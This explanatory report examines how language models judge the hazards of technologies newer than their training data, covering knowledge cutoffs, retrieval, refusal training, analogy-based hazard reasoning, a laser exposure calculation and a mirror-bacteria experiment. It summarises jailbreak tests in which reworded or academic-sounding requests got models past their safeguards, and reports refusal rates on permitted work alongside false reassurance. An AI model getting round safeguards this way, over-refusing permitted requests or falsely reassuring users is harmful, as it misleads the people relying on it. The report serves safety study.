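# Judging the hazards of technologies that postdate a model's knowledge cutoff

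## What a model lacks when a technology is newer than its training data

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text from a very large collection of existing text. Its developer stops collecting text at some point, spends months training and testing the model, and then releases it with its parameters (the numbers that hold what it learned) fixed. The *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. A *post-cutoff technology* is a device, protocol, program or biotechnology tool that appeared after that date. When people ask the model for help with one, its only information about that technology comes from the user or a search. This matters for safety because the last thing people discover about a technology is often its *hazards*, meaning the properties that can cause harm through accident or misuse.

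Three invented requests give an idea of the range:

- A householder pastes in the product page of a home battery with a new cell chemistry, on sale since last month, and asks how to mount two of them in the cupboard under the stairs.
- A programmer asks the model to add a three-week-old software package to a website, so that the site can open files that customers upload.
- A technician wants help setting up a new benchtop DNA synthesiser (a machine that builds DNA strands to order) to make longer strands than its quick-start guide covers.

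A new battery, software package and DNA synthesiser may all be safe. But the battery might give off flammable gas as it ages, the package might run any code hidden in a file, or the synthesiser might have no check to stop it building genes of a dangerous virus. The model can't recall anything about these products because they are newer than its training data.

### How old a model's knowledge is

According to *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), developers seldom keep training a model after release because doing so is impractical for large models and risks "catastrophic forgetting", in which new data damages what the model already knew. New knowledge therefore mostly arrives with new models, while some old ones remain available. In June 2026, Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* still listed Claude Opus 3, with training data up to August 2023,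 beside Claude Fable 5, with data up to January 2026. Anyone who asked Opus 3 about a new battery that month was relying on knowledge nearly three years old.

The stated cutoff date is a rough guide to what a model knows. Anthropic publishes both a "training data cutoff" and a "reliable knowledge cutoff" for each model. The second is the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". The two dates can coincide, but for Claude Sonnet 4.5 Anthropic lists a training data cutoff of July 2025 and a reliable knowledge cutoff of January 2025.

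*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) explains how such a gap can arise. The paper introduced the term *effective cutoff* for the date of the version of a resource, such as Wikipedia or the tax code, that a model's knowledge matches best. To find it for Wikipedia, the team collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on them, which is low when the model predicts the text easily. The effective cutoff is the month with the lowest perplexity. For the open RedPajamas models it was in mid-2019, although their training data included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

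Cheng and colleagues examined the public training data and found two causes. A web crawl from 2023 contains a lot of old text, including versions of Wikipedia pages from as far back as 2016. The software that should remove duplicates also misses copies that differ slightly, so the old versions accumulate. Over 80% of the Wikipedia text in the RedPajamas data predated 2023. Models trained only on the Pile, another public dataset, matched their stated Wikipedia date well. The Pile's curators had deliberately included the newest copy of Wikipedia three times.

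The mechanism that Cheng and colleagues describe also applies to hazards, although they did not study them. If hundreds of web pages praise a product at launch and one recall notice follows a year later, a model trained on all of them may still learn mainly the praise.

Later measurements of newer models show that their knowledge thins out before the cutoff. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested models without search on 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts, sorted by the month each fact became public. It fitted a curve to the monthly scores to find when accuracy starts to fall and when it reaches its floor. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy reached its floor in June 2026, the model's stated cutoff, but had begun to fall in October 2025. The floor also varied by subject, coming in March 2026 for market movements and in August for economic policy. A stated cutoff can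 also be too early. OpenAI gives 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, but the model's accuracy did not reach its floor until June.

Tests on different subjects can give very different knowledge cutoffs for the same model. Meta states a cutoff of December 2023 for Llama 3.3 70B. Pęzik and colleagues found the last sharp drop in its performance on news questions in September 2023. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on share prices, economic statistics and interest-rate decisions, and found that its accuracy fell to chance level after mid-2021. Exact monthly figures are harder to retain than headlines, which probably explains much of the difference. Safety-relevant details in a data sheet are arguably more like those figures than like headlines.

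A model can be wrong about whether the battery is new to it, so asking it does not settle the matter either. Llama went on claiming to know the financial facts until early 2023, seven quarters after its accuracy had collapsed. GPT-5 made the opposite error, claiming to know the answer to only 38% of the questions when it answered 76% correctly.

A model may also understand even a good description of a new technology less well than one of an old technology, because the vocabulary and subject matter have changed. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) trained a separate small model on each year of web text and tested it on the other years. Prediction got worse as the gap between the years widened, and it got worse faster when the test text was newer than the training text. This result only suggests a problem with understanding, because the models were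 tiny by current standards, at 411 million parameters, and predicting text is not the same as understanding it.

### Background knowledge, context and retrieval

*Background knowledge* is what a model learned in training and can use without a document. *Context* is the text it receives at the time of the request: the user's message, any instructions from the company running the service, and any documents. For the battery, the context is one product page. The model relies on background knowledge for the rest, such as what batteries generally do when they overheat.

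Knowledge cutoffs aren't sharp, so it is hard to tell from dates alone what a model already knows and what it doesn't. *FutureBench* (2026), a set of 3,629 questions about events between 2020 and 2026, first has each model answer without a passage, then tests how it uses one. Without the first step, a test could count an answer the model remembered as one it got from the passage.

*Retrieval* adds documents to the context automatically (the usual name is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). It has three steps.

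1. **The query.** The model, or software around it, turns the request into search terms, perhaps the battery's name plus "wall mounting".
2. **The documents.** A search engine ranks pages from the web or from a private collection, and the software places the top passages in the model's context.
3. **The answer.** The model writes its reply from the request and the passages, with its background knowledge still at work.

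A model that searches the web can miss the hazard at each step. A query about wall mounting brings up mounting guides, but it may miss a fire investigator's report that doesn't use those words. The ranking may favour the maker's own pages. In the last step, the model may rely on older knowledge that the retrieved passages contradict, since deployed models sometimes treat recent facts as false. Pęzik and colleagues add that a model with a search tool may not detect that a question depends on the date, and so may not search. The model may also have no search tool, since an organisation's administrator can disable web search, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*.

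Retrieval also does not change the model's parameters. It can supply information about the battery, but it does not retrain the model's habits of caution, and some experiments suggest that retrieved text can weaken them.

### How a model learns to refuse

After its first phase of training, a model will continue any kind of text, including harmful text. It learns *refusal* (declining to give some or all of the help requested) mainly in a second phase. Anthropic (2026) says in general terms that its current models are pretrained on large datasets and then undergo "substantial post-training" to bring their behaviour into line with a written statement of values. Commonly, people or other models write example requests, some dangerous and some harmless. Training then makes good replies more likely, such as a refusal to help build a bomb or an explanation of how fireworks get their colours. In this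 training, the model either imitates example answers or has its own attempts scored.

People write training examples about dangers they already know. The model learns something broader than those examples, so it may well refuse to help with a new explosive because the request resembles requests about old ones. But a question about a new home battery with a fault resembles many harmless questions about home batteries, and nobody could have written a training example about a fault in a product that did not yet exist.

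As a second layer, developers use separate programs to screen conversations, but these also start from known categories. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns *known* chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if a person with only basic technical training could get substantial help from it in making one, and the company uses automated filters to block such help. New weapons come under a higher threshold. For its stronger model Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic uses broader safeguards that also limit access to biology research capabilities with both good and harmful uses. That approach could catch the DNA synthesiser request even if nobody had heard of the machine, but it would also catch a lot of ordinary laboratory work.

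### From release to official classification

Knowledge of a hazard usually builds up in a certain order after a technology appears.

| Stage | What a search can find | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Release | An announcement, a product page | Nearly everything about failure |
| The maker's own documents | A manual, a data sheet, warnings about uses that the maker foresaw | Other uses, and faults that the maker missed or kept quiet |
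| Independent tests | Reviews, measurements, code audits | Rare failures and deliberate abuse |
| Recognition of a hazard | Incident reports, a researcher's warning, a recall | Agreement on how serious it is |
| Official classification | A regulation, a safety standard, an entry in a vulnerability database | Little, if the search reaches it |
| Inclusion in a later model's training | All of this, now also as background knowledge | Any benefit to models already in use |

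This order is typical, but it can vary. A researcher can find a flaw in the software package on the day it is released and register it the same week. With the battery, it might take two hot summers for anyone to see a pattern in the fires. Some hazards never get an official label, and a label doesn't help a model without access to it.

Pęzik and colleagues found a case of that last kind while testing Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They asked, indirectly, whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for intervention. The European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024. The model, which Meta released that July, gave guidance based on older, less protective American thresholds, without warning that they might be out of date. This is one anecdote, and lead is not a new technology, but the model missed the latest official limit even though the danger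 had been known for generations.

When a technology is new, the absence of safety warnings is weak evidence that it is safe. Suppose that one new product in twenty has a serious hazard, that safe products never attract warnings, and that a search finds every warning there is. Suppose also that 2% of the dangerous products have drawn a public warning after one month, and 80% after two years. These figures are made up to show the pattern. A search that finds no warning after a month lowers the probability of a hazard only from 5% to 4.9%, so it is almost worthless. The same empty search after two years lowers it to about 1%. A model is therefore mistaken if it finds "no known safety issues" equally reassuring in both cases, and the first case is the common one for post-cutoff technologies.

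### Accident, misuse and the two kinds of error

*Misuse* differs from an *accident* in that someone intends the harm. The battery is clearly an accident risk. The software package is harder to classify, because the programmer means well and the danger comes from a stranger who uploads a malicious file. With the synthesiser, the person asking might intend harm, but an honest technician could ask in the same words.

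The right reply depends on who is asking. The householder needs and would welcome a warning about the gas, and could mount the batteries anyway if the model refused without explanation. Someone planning misuse may want the very information a warning contains, so withholding help makes more sense in that case.

A model can judge something dangerous to be safe (*false reassurance*), as in the lead example, or something safe to be dangerous (a *false alarm*). A model that refused everything unfamiliar would avoid false reassurance, but it would be useless for anything new.

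Developers run tests that roughly measure how often a model helps with forbidden requests and how often it refuses permitted ones. Anthropic gave its models 61 coding requests that break its rules, such as writing malware, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, and ran each ten times. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 66.6% of the forbidden requests and helped with 88.7% of the permitted ones. Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% and helped with 98.9%, so a developer can reduce both errors at once.

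The rates look different when dangerous requests are rare. If 50 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, the same one in twenty as before, Haiku 4.5 would help with about 17 of the dangerous ones and fail to help with about 107 of the safe ones. Haiku 5.5 would help with about 8 of the dangerous ones and fail to help with about 10 of the safe ones. Refusals are an imperfect measure of judgement, though, because a model can recognise a danger and help anyway. Anthropic had also sorted these requests into forbidden and permitted beforehand, so the error rates could be a good deal worse for a package that nobody has yet examined.

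## Ways to infer danger from a description alone

When nobody has examined a new product yet, a model has to judge it from the description in its context and from background knowledge about similar things. *Can Large Language Models Identify Novel Threats*, a May 2026 post on LessWrong (an online forum where many AI safety researchers write), proposes six ways a model might do this. It covers subjects that scientists consider dangerous but that are not yet on any official list. Its main example is mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. In a 2025 experiment by Kevin Esvelt, models struggled to recognise mirror life as a threat.

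The six routes are hypotheses. The author introduces them with "I suspect", reports no results, and leaves the structured conversations with several models to later instalments.

| Route | What the model would notice | The post's example |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary triggering | An alarming word | Help with a bomb, as against help with making acetone |
| Category matching | A likeness to a forbidden category | Treating the precursors of mirror RNA as drug laws treat the precursors of a drug |
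| Principled inference | That helping in this conversation could lead to harm, however the user frames it | Asking for the operating conditions that make a reactor produce plutonium, as against asking whether it could |
| Actionability | A request for instructions instead of general knowledge | Building part of an atomic bomb, as against the history of the first ones |
| User sophistication | An expert's level of detail | Optimising a silencer for a particular rifle, as against asking how silencers work |
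| Model inference | That an innocent-looking question is a step towards something harmful | Asking about steel alloys for fast-spinning machinery, possibly a uranium centrifuge |

The routes for judging a post-cutoff technology differ in what they rely on. Vocabulary triggering needs familiar words, and category matching needs a resemblance to a known hazard. Actionability, user sophistication and much of principled inference depend on the purpose of the request. Model inference and the rest of principled inference depend on what the technology physically does. The routes that depend on purpose can't identify the risk of an accident, because the householder with the new battery has no bad purpose.

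### Familiar words

Vocabulary triggering, or reacting to words associated with danger, can work on a product the model has never encountered. If a new battery's product page mentions a flammable electrolyte, the model already knows what "flammable" means. But the maker writes that page and may avoid such words. A new product's name has no associations yet, and the maker will probably choose one that sounds safe. Vocabulary triggering also causes false alarms, as when a programmer asks how to kill a child process, which only means stopping a program that another program started.

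Some evidence suggests that models rely too much on wording. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 94 kinds of risk. Nearly all of the models did well on long-established subjects such as hate speech and illegal activity, but they did worse on newer ones, including AI in scientific research and AI agents that act with little supervision. The team thinks this is because developers defined the older risks first and have built them into training data and filters ever since. It also thinks the defences remain "largely biased toward superficial semantic filtering", so they react to prohibited vocabulary more than to intentions or consequences.

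The team also tried five jailbreaking methods, which disguise or reword a forbidden request to get past a model's training. On basic content safety, the Llama models' failure rate rose at least several-fold, while the Claude models held up well and in some cases failed less often. In science ethics and environmental safety, several models gave away specialised knowledge when the request looked like an academic enquiry or a question about improving a process.

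This is indirect evidence for the problem here. The team inferred the explanation about training data from a pattern in the scores, and nobody tested it separately. A new subject of risk also differs from a new product. Still, if rewording a request can hide a danger that developers have known about for years, an unfamiliar product name could presumably hide one too. The difference between Llama and Claude suggests that developers can reduce the problem.

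### Resemblance to a known hazard

A model trained on thousands of reports of lithium-ion fires may treat any new home battery as a fire risk. This works if the new battery shares the feature that made the old ones dangerous. But if the new battery has a water-based electrolyte that doesn't burn, the model may raise a false alarm.

Mistaking a dangerous technology for a harmless one is worse than the reverse. Suppose a new software package "loads saved projects". Hundreds of harmless packages do the same, so the request looks ordinary. But if the package rebuilds live program objects from the file, as Python's pickle module does, a malicious file can run its own code. The package's safety depends on how it works, so the right comparison is pickle rather than the harmless packages that serve the same purpose.

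Toxicologists have the same problem with untested chemicals, and they have strict rules for it. *Read-across* means predicting a property of an untested substance from test results on similar ones. Companies use it to avoid testing every substance on animals. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) judges their predictions with a published method, ECHA's *Read-Across Assessment Framework (RAAF)* (2017). Under this framework, the two substances must have similar structures, but similarity alone is never enough. The company also has to provide:

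- the exact identity of both substances, including impurities, which can change the hazard
- a hypothesis that explains why the shared structure should produce the same effect
- an account of the structural differences, and why they either don't matter or change the effect in a regular way
- a separate case for each property, since two chemicals that irritate the skin equally may differ in whether they cause cancer

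The hypothesis can be that the body or the environment turns both substances into the same compound, or that different compounds act in the same way. For example, the body converts short-chain unsaturated alcohols into reactive compounds that cause damage by the same mechanism, so toxicologists have used liver-toxicity results for one of them, 2-propen-1-ol, as a worst case for the others. A report by the Nordic Council of Ministers (2025) describes comparison with one or a few similar chemicals as useful when they share a known mechanism.

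A model could make the same kind of argument about the battery. Lithium-ion cells give off flammable gas when they overheat because their electrolyte contains organic solvents. If the new cell contains similar solvents, it will probably do the same. This prediction is reasonable, but the model needs to know what the electrolyte is, which a product page may well omit. The argument also doesn't cover how hot the cell must get first or how poisonous the gas is.

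Toxicologists also limit how far they extend a comparison. The Nordic report uses the term *applicability domain* for the rules that define where a prediction is reliable. Phone and home batteries may share a chemistry, but a home battery stores hundreds of times as much energy, so experience with phones is a poor guide to the size of a home battery fire.

ECHA lets a company treat a tested substance as the worst case for an untested one only if the company has reason to expect the untested one to be less hazardous. A model that treats a new battery as "at worst like lithium-ion" makes the same assumption without such a reason, and the new chemistry could be more hazardous.

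ECHA does not fill in missing evidence itself, and it can reject the prediction solely because the documentation is too thin to assess. A model asked about the battery will likewise often have a plausible comparison but no evidence to confirm it.

### The purpose of the request

A model needs to know less about a product if it infers danger from the user's purpose. If someone says they want to hurt a neighbour, the danger is clear whatever tool they ask about. Most people who intend harm won't say so, which is why the post relies on indirect signs such as expert detail and requests for instructions.

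Those signs get weaker when the technology is new. The model has little general knowledge to offer about a three-week-old software package, and most people who ask about one want to install or use it, so nearly every request is for instructions. Actionability also measures how much the model's help would matter if the product were dangerous, not whether it is dangerous. User sophistication fails as a sign because a user who pastes in the manual sounds like an expert when the technical vocabulary comes from the manual.

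The Chemical Weapons Convention judges chemicals by their purpose, even those that are on no list. *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, explains that the treaty defines permitted purposes rather than forbidden ones. Every toxic chemical, and every precursor of one, counts as a weapon unless it is for a permitted purpose. This rule is called the *general purpose criterion*. Under a related "principle of consistency", the type and quantity of the chemical must also fit the peaceful purpose that a country claims for it.

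The ban therefore covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet, and The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* says this was intended. It also covers very common chemicals such as chlorine, which is used in industry but becomes a chemical weapon when someone releases it to hurt people.

The treaty also has three schedules, which list chemicals whose facilities are subject to verification. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, from the Indian authority that implements the treaty, gives toxicity, past use in chemical warfare and commercial usefulness as the grounds for choosing these chemicals. Under the guidelines in NACWC's *Annexure on Chemicals*, a chemical can qualify for Schedule 3 either because someone has already produced, stockpiled or used it as a weapon or because its toxicity and other properties would make it usable as one. A model that refuses only what resembles its training examples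 has something like the schedules but lacks anything like the treaty's general rule.

Copying the general rule would not be straightforward, though, because it requires three facts that a prompt rarely contains:

- **Whether the thing can do harm.** The rule applies to chemicals that can kill, incapacitate or permanently injure through their action on living things. Someone has to establish that first. The criterion sorts uses of a toxic chemical and does nothing to discover that a new chemical is toxic.
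- **The real purpose.** Inspectors can visit a factory and check what a country has told them. A model usually has only the user's word.
- **The quantity.** People asking for help with a method often don't say how much they want to make.

The principle of consistency is the one a model could apply most easily. Suppose a technician says that a new DNA synthesiser is for making primers, which are strands of about 20 letters that laboratories use to copy a stretch of DNA. A request for strands thousands of letters long doesn't fit that purpose. The model can notice this without knowing anything about the machine, because primers are much older than the machine is. But the mismatch is only a reason to ask, since laboratories often change projects. A developer can write such rules into a policy for the model, but the model will still lack facts about the machine.

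### Physical and functional properties

The remaining approach is to work out what the product does and what could follow from that. A home battery stores a lot of energy, and a fire in the cupboard under the stairs could block the way out of the house. The model can infer this without details of the cell chemistry, and it can infer the risk of a package that opens strangers' files in the same way. The synthesiser requires one more step of reasoning. Laboratories usually order DNA from companies, many of which check orders for dangerous sequences, and a machine on the user's own bench bypasses that check.

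This is the most promising route for post-cutoff technologies, because physics and the basic ways software fails don't change at the knowledge cutoff. It is also the hardest for the model, which has to connect facts that the user never put together and can connect them wrongly.

The post's example of model inference is a question about which commercially available steel alloys can take the stress of spinning above 500 revolutions per minute at high temperatures. According to the post, someone with the relevant knowledge would immediately recognise a uranium centrifuge. But a household washing machine spins at twice that speed, and the question fits turbines and industrial fans at least as well. A model that reasoned this way would raise false alarms about many mechanical engineers.

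The author also asks whether a model too unsophisticated to recognise a harmful step could help with it at all. If it couldn't, a weak model's ignorance would act as a safeguard. That may hold when the model has to answer from background knowledge. It is much less convincing for a post-cutoff technology, where the instructions are often already in the context. A model can turn a synthesiser manual into a checklist without understanding what the machine could make, because rewriting instructions takes less knowledge than recognising what they could lead to.

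A model can infer from a description that any program which opens uploaded files might have a dangerous flaw, or that a battery might burn. Even with good reasoning, it needs measurements to know whether a particular program has such a flaw or how likely the battery is to burn.

The European Union's main law on chemicals, REACH, requires companies to measure a substance's hazards or justify not doing so. A company generally has to register a substance before selling it in quantity, and according to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), the registration must contain a complete dossier. The requirements range from skin irritation and cancer studies to tests on the early life stages of fish. A company may fill a gap with read-across, which uses data from similar substances, but it has to state that it has done so and justify each case. A user's prompt about a new product seldom contains this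 kind of information. It might include only a phrase such as "safety tested", without the name of the test or the result.

### A worked example: a laser rust remover

A numerical example best shows the difference between spotting a hazard and measuring it. Suppose that a company has just released a handheld laser tool that strips rust from metal. According to the product page, the laser emits a continuous 100 W beam at a wavelength of 1064 nanometres, and the tool needs no sandpaper or chemicals. A user wants help cleaning the railings outside a shop, next to a busy pavement.

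A model can judge the tool's danger much better from its physical properties than from its resemblance to something like a wire brush. Light at 1064 nm is near-infrared, which the eye focuses onto the retina just as it does visible light. People can't see it, so they don't blink or turn away. The tool's 100 W output is 20,000 times the power of a 5-milliwatt laser pointer. A model can tell from textbook physics, without any newer information, that the tool is plainly dangerous to the eyes of anyone in the beam.

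**The exposure limit.** How far a laser's danger extends depends first on the *maximum permissible exposure* (MPE), the highest level of laser light that should cause no injury. Schulmeister (2024), in *Comparison of laser induced corneal injury thresholds with safety limits*, names three documents that set such limits for the eye: the international standard IEC 60825-1, the American standard ANSI Z136.1, and the guidelines of the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP).

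For a continuous near-infrared beam from a small source, the ICNIRP limit for exposures of 10 seconds or more is 10 × C_A × C_C watts per square metre, where C_A and C_C are wavelength correction factors. A regulation table from the Norwegian labour inspectorate, Arbeidstilsynet, gives C_A as 5 between 1050 and 1400 nm and C_C as 1 between 700 and 1150 nm, so the limit at 1064 nm is 50 W/m². The ICNIRP guidelines date from 2013. The commission's later *Comments on the 2013 ICNIRP Laser Guidelines* mainly concerns extended sources, which are less common than small ones.

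The right exposure time to assume for an accident with this tool is 10 seconds. The University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Laser Safety Calculation Guide* (2024), which follows the 2022 edition of the American standard, uses that figure for someone who accidentally looks into a near-infrared beam. For visible light it uses a quarter of a second, because people react to the glare.

A laser beam widens as it travels, so its power spreads over a larger area. The *nominal ocular hazard distance* is the distance beyond which the beam no longer exceeds the limit. Let P be the beam's power, a its diameter as it leaves the tool, and θ (theta) its divergence, the angle at which it spreads.

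1. At distance r, the beam has a diameter of a + rθ.
2. Its power covers a circle with an area of π(a + rθ)²/4, so the average power per square metre is 4P/(π(a + rθ)²).
3. Setting this equal to the MPE and solving for r gives r = (√(4P/(π·MPE)) − a)/θ.

A 100 W beam has to spread to a width of 1.6 metres before its intensity falls to a limit of 50 W/m². If the beam starts 1 cm wide and has a divergence of 1 milliradian, it widens by 1 millimetre per metre, and the hazard distance is about 1.6 kilometres. With a divergence of 60 milliradians, it widens by 6 centimetres per metre, and the distance is only about 26 metres.

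Both values are realistic. A bare laser beam may well spread at around 1 milliradian. A cleaning tool probably focuses its beam on the metal with a lens, and the beam spreads quickly beyond the focus. A lens with a focal length of 17 cm makes a 1 cm beam spread at about 60 milliradians. The Nebraska guide has separate formulas for a bare beam, a beam with a lens, and light from a fibre. The product page in this example mentions neither the lens nor the divergence, so the description fits both distances, and one is 60 times the other.

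Other likely errors in the calculation matter much less. The University of Essex's *Calculating Nominal Ocular Hazard Distance Guidance* (2014) gives a limit of 25 W/m² for accidental exposure to a continuous visible beam. If the model used that figure by mistake, it would calculate distances of 2.2 kilometres and 37 metres. A tool with twice the power would give the same result, because the distance grows only with the square root of the power.

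Differing definitions of beam width can cause an error of similar size. Makers often measure the width out to where the beam's intensity has dropped to about 14% of the peak (1/e²), while safety calculations measure it to about 37% (1/e). For a beam with the usual bell-shaped profile, the safety figure is smaller by a factor of 1.4. If the maker's 60 milliradians used the wider definition, the true hazard distance would be about 37 metres, not 26. Even a model trained on both definitions would need the maker to state which one the page used.

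The missing divergence figure matters very little for the people on the pavement. Three metres from the tool, even a beam that spreads at 60 milliradians is 19 cm wide and delivers about 3,500 W/m², which is 70 times the limit. The model can therefore tell the user with confidence not to run the tool there without a barrier that blocks the beam. The divergence matters for people further away, such as a driver 100 metres down the road or someone at a window half a kilometre away, who are well outside the hazard distance at 60 milliradians but well inside it at 1.

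Reflections depend on the surface of the railings, which the user hasn't described either. The Nebraska guide recommends assuming that a surface reflects all of the light when its reflectivity is unknown. On that assumption, light scattered from a matte surface stays above the limit out to about 80 cm. A flat, shiny surface is much worse because it can redirect the beam without spreading it. Metal also tends to get shinier as the rust comes off.

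The University of Essex notes that the limits include a safety factor, so someone standing a kilometre away from a beam with a hazard distance of 1.6 km may come to no harm. It also says that nobody should rely on the distance as the only control. If employees are helping the user clean the railings, a rough calculation may not satisfy the law. The EU directive on optical radiation at work requires employers to assess their workers' exposure and, if necessary, to measure or calculate it.

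A model's most likely mistake here is to assume a value for the missing divergence without saying so. If it assumes 60 milliradians and the user has removed the lens, it will give a safe distance of 26 metres when the hazard reaches more than a kilometre further. If it assumes 1 milliradian and the lens is in place, it will warn a shopkeeper about a hazard to people 1.6 km away, and the shopkeeper may stop listening. A better answer would give both distances, explain that the right one depends on whether the lens is in place, and ask the user to find the divergence in the manual.

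## Experiments in which the model has no knowledge of the hazard

To test whether a model can work out an unfamiliar hazard, a researcher needs one that the model has never read about but that somebody already understands, so that the answers can be graded. Such cases are rare. A researcher can test a model on a new hazard shortly before experts publish their findings, or train a model on data that omits a known one.

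### The mirror bacteria experiment

*Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) describes a chance in late 2024 to test models on a hazard before it was made public. A group of scientists was about to publish a 299-page report warning that releasing mirror bacteria, the single-celled form of mirror life, could be catastrophic for plants, animals and people. Esvelt had co-written the report, which came out on 12 December 2024, so he knew its conclusions when they were not yet public or in the models' training data.

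He recruited twelve people with graduate training in biology who had not heard of the report. He randomly assigned ten to use Claude Sonnet 3.5 with web search, and two to use web search alone. They had an hour to predict what would happen if someone released a mirror version of the bacterium *E. coli*. A rubric based on the report gave up to 100 points for correct predictions and for explaining the mechanisms behind them.

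Esvelt added two comparisons. He graded a 2010 WIRED article about mirror microbes to see how far public information would get someone. He also put the questions to Sonnet and the smaller Haiku 3.5 himself, trying not to reveal anything that would earn points. He stopped after 15 minutes and submitted each model's own summary of the conversation.

| Answer | Number | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
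| Biologists with Sonnet 3.5 and web search | 10 people | 28.5 (mean) |
| Biologists with web search alone | 2 people | 43.5 (mean) |
| The 2010 magazine article | 1 article | 36 |
| Sonnet 3.5, prompted by Esvelt | 1 conversation | 80.2 |
| Haiku 3.5, prompted by Esvelt | 1 conversation | about 5 |

Sonnet gave the biologists no measurable help. On average, they scored lower than a fourteen-year-old magazine article. The two people without Sonnet did better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and a group of two is too small to show much. If one of them had scored 20 points lower, their average would have been 33.5.

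The score of 80.2 suggests that Sonnet already had most of the biological knowledge it needed. It could reach the report's main conclusions under repeated questioning, but it did not give them to biologists who did not know what to look for.

### How the model misled the participants

Sonnet most often misled the participants by asserting that mirror *E. coli* would be unable to grow because it could not use most of the food in nature. The claim about food is largely true, but most participants missed that an organism that grows slowly can still spread if very little kills it. One participant wrote that the organism could be dangerous if it established itself, but would be at a severe disadvantage against ordinary bacteria. The mistake about growth made the later dangers seem irrelevant.

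A model could make the same kind of mistake with the home battery. If the product page mentions a water-based electrolyte, the model may conclude that the battery can't cause a fire because the electrolyte doesn't burn. But some water-based batteries give off hydrogen, which is very flammable, when they overcharge.

Sonnet's answer was also close to expert opinion at the time. All 43 people who wrote the report and a shorter article published with it at first doubted that mirror bacteria could flourish in the wild, and many changed their minds only after a long investigation. A model trained on text from before that investigation would have learned the doubts. This makes the error more forgivable, but it also means that a model can't treat general agreement as evidence of safety when hardly anyone has studied the question.

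Haiku did worse. It said that mirror bacteria could not survive in any environment, and it did not change its answer when Esvelt repeatedly asked it to explain and give examples. It also got basic facts about laboratory growth media wrong. So some models lack the background knowledge to find a hazard, and asking them further questions doesn't fix this.

Esvelt attributes part of the difference between his result and the participants' to his prompting. The participants largely accepted Sonnet's first claims, while he asked for examples, extrapolations and a reappraisal whether or not the model had been right. Anyone could make the same requests about a new battery or software package without knowing what was wrong with it. But Esvelt also knew which subjects mattered and could steer away from tangents. A fairer test of the prompting would give his generic questions to people who had never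 heard of the report.

### Four stages of ability

From these results Esvelt proposes four stages, which depend on how much the person asking needs to know:

1. The model can't reason correctly about the threat even when an expert who already knows of it asks the questions. Haiku 3.5 was at this stage for mirror life.
2. The model can do so for an expert who already knows of the threat, but not for other experts. This was Sonnet 3.5.
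3. The model can reveal the threat to an expert who doesn't know of it.
4. The model can reveal it to someone with no relevant skill.

Esvelt worries about misuse because a Stage 3 model could give a weapons researcher a new idea and a Stage 4 model could give one to almost anybody. The same ability could help prevent accidents. The householder with the new battery has no relevant skill and doesn't know about the gas, so only a model at something like Stage 4 would mention it. A Stage 2 model would be of little use, because someone who already knew about the gas wouldn't need the warning.

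Esvelt says the stages are a simplification. Skill varies continuously, a model may give different answers to the same question, and it may be at different stages for different threats. A new model could also skip a stage. He still thinks Stage 2 could serve as an early warning, because it would give developers time to add safeguards before a later model reveals the same threat to people who don't know of it.

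### How much weight the scores can bear

Esvelt calls the experiment a case study, which is a fair term because it had twelve participants, one hazard and one expert conversation with each model. An AI developer that had advance warning of the report ran a smaller pilot, which suggested that another leading model also fell short of Stage 3. The pilot gives the result some support, but it tested the same hazard.

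The most serious problem with Sonnet's score of 80.2 is that Esvelt may have given it hints. He knew the rubric while he was prompting, and an expert can give away a lot by choosing which claims to follow up on. He acknowledges that he can't rule this out, or be confident that Sonnet and Haiku got equal help. Haiku's score shows that his questions alone were not enough to produce a good answer, but Sonnet might still have done worse without them.

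To grade the answers, Sonnet 3.5 extracted the relevant phrases from each one, and five separate model instances then scored them. Sonnet was selecting from a summary it had written itself, and it may have been better at picking out its own phrasing. The rubric deducted points for contradicting the report, so a low score could mean that a participant had missed the mechanisms or had confidently called the organism harmless, which are very different failures in a safety judgement.

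Finally, the participants asked only for predictions of what would happen after a release, not for help making anything. The answers therefore don't show whether a model would have refused a practical request. A model might have refused without foreseeing the danger, because the words sounded alarming (the vocabulary route described earlier), or it might have foreseen the danger and helped anyway.

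### Newer models

Rerunning the experiment on the models of 2026 would test memory as much as reasoning about mirror bacteria. The report has been public since December 2024, so the training data of later models probably includes it, or at least news coverage of it.

Newer models are better at biology. According to *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, scores are rising on every biology test on the speaker's dashboard, and models have overtaken human experts on many of them in the past two years. Sonnet 3.5's poor result is therefore a bad guide to what a current model would do. But most of these tests ask questions that somebody already knew to ask, and the biologists in Esvelt's experiment failed because they didn't know what to ask.

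One informal report describes a model at Stage 3. Slides on a California State Assembly website, which cite Esvelt's experiment, describe a model that designed a new toxin using a biological fact the presenter did not know. The presenter calls it the first such case they had seen. The anecdote concerns a different threat, and the slides still show question marks for Stages 3 and 4 on mirror life. Someone had presumably asked for the toxin design, so the case is better evidence of the model's ability than of whether it would volunteer a warning. MIT Media Lab's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* reports that Esvelt has continued to probe leading chatbots and considered some of the replies too dangerous to share.

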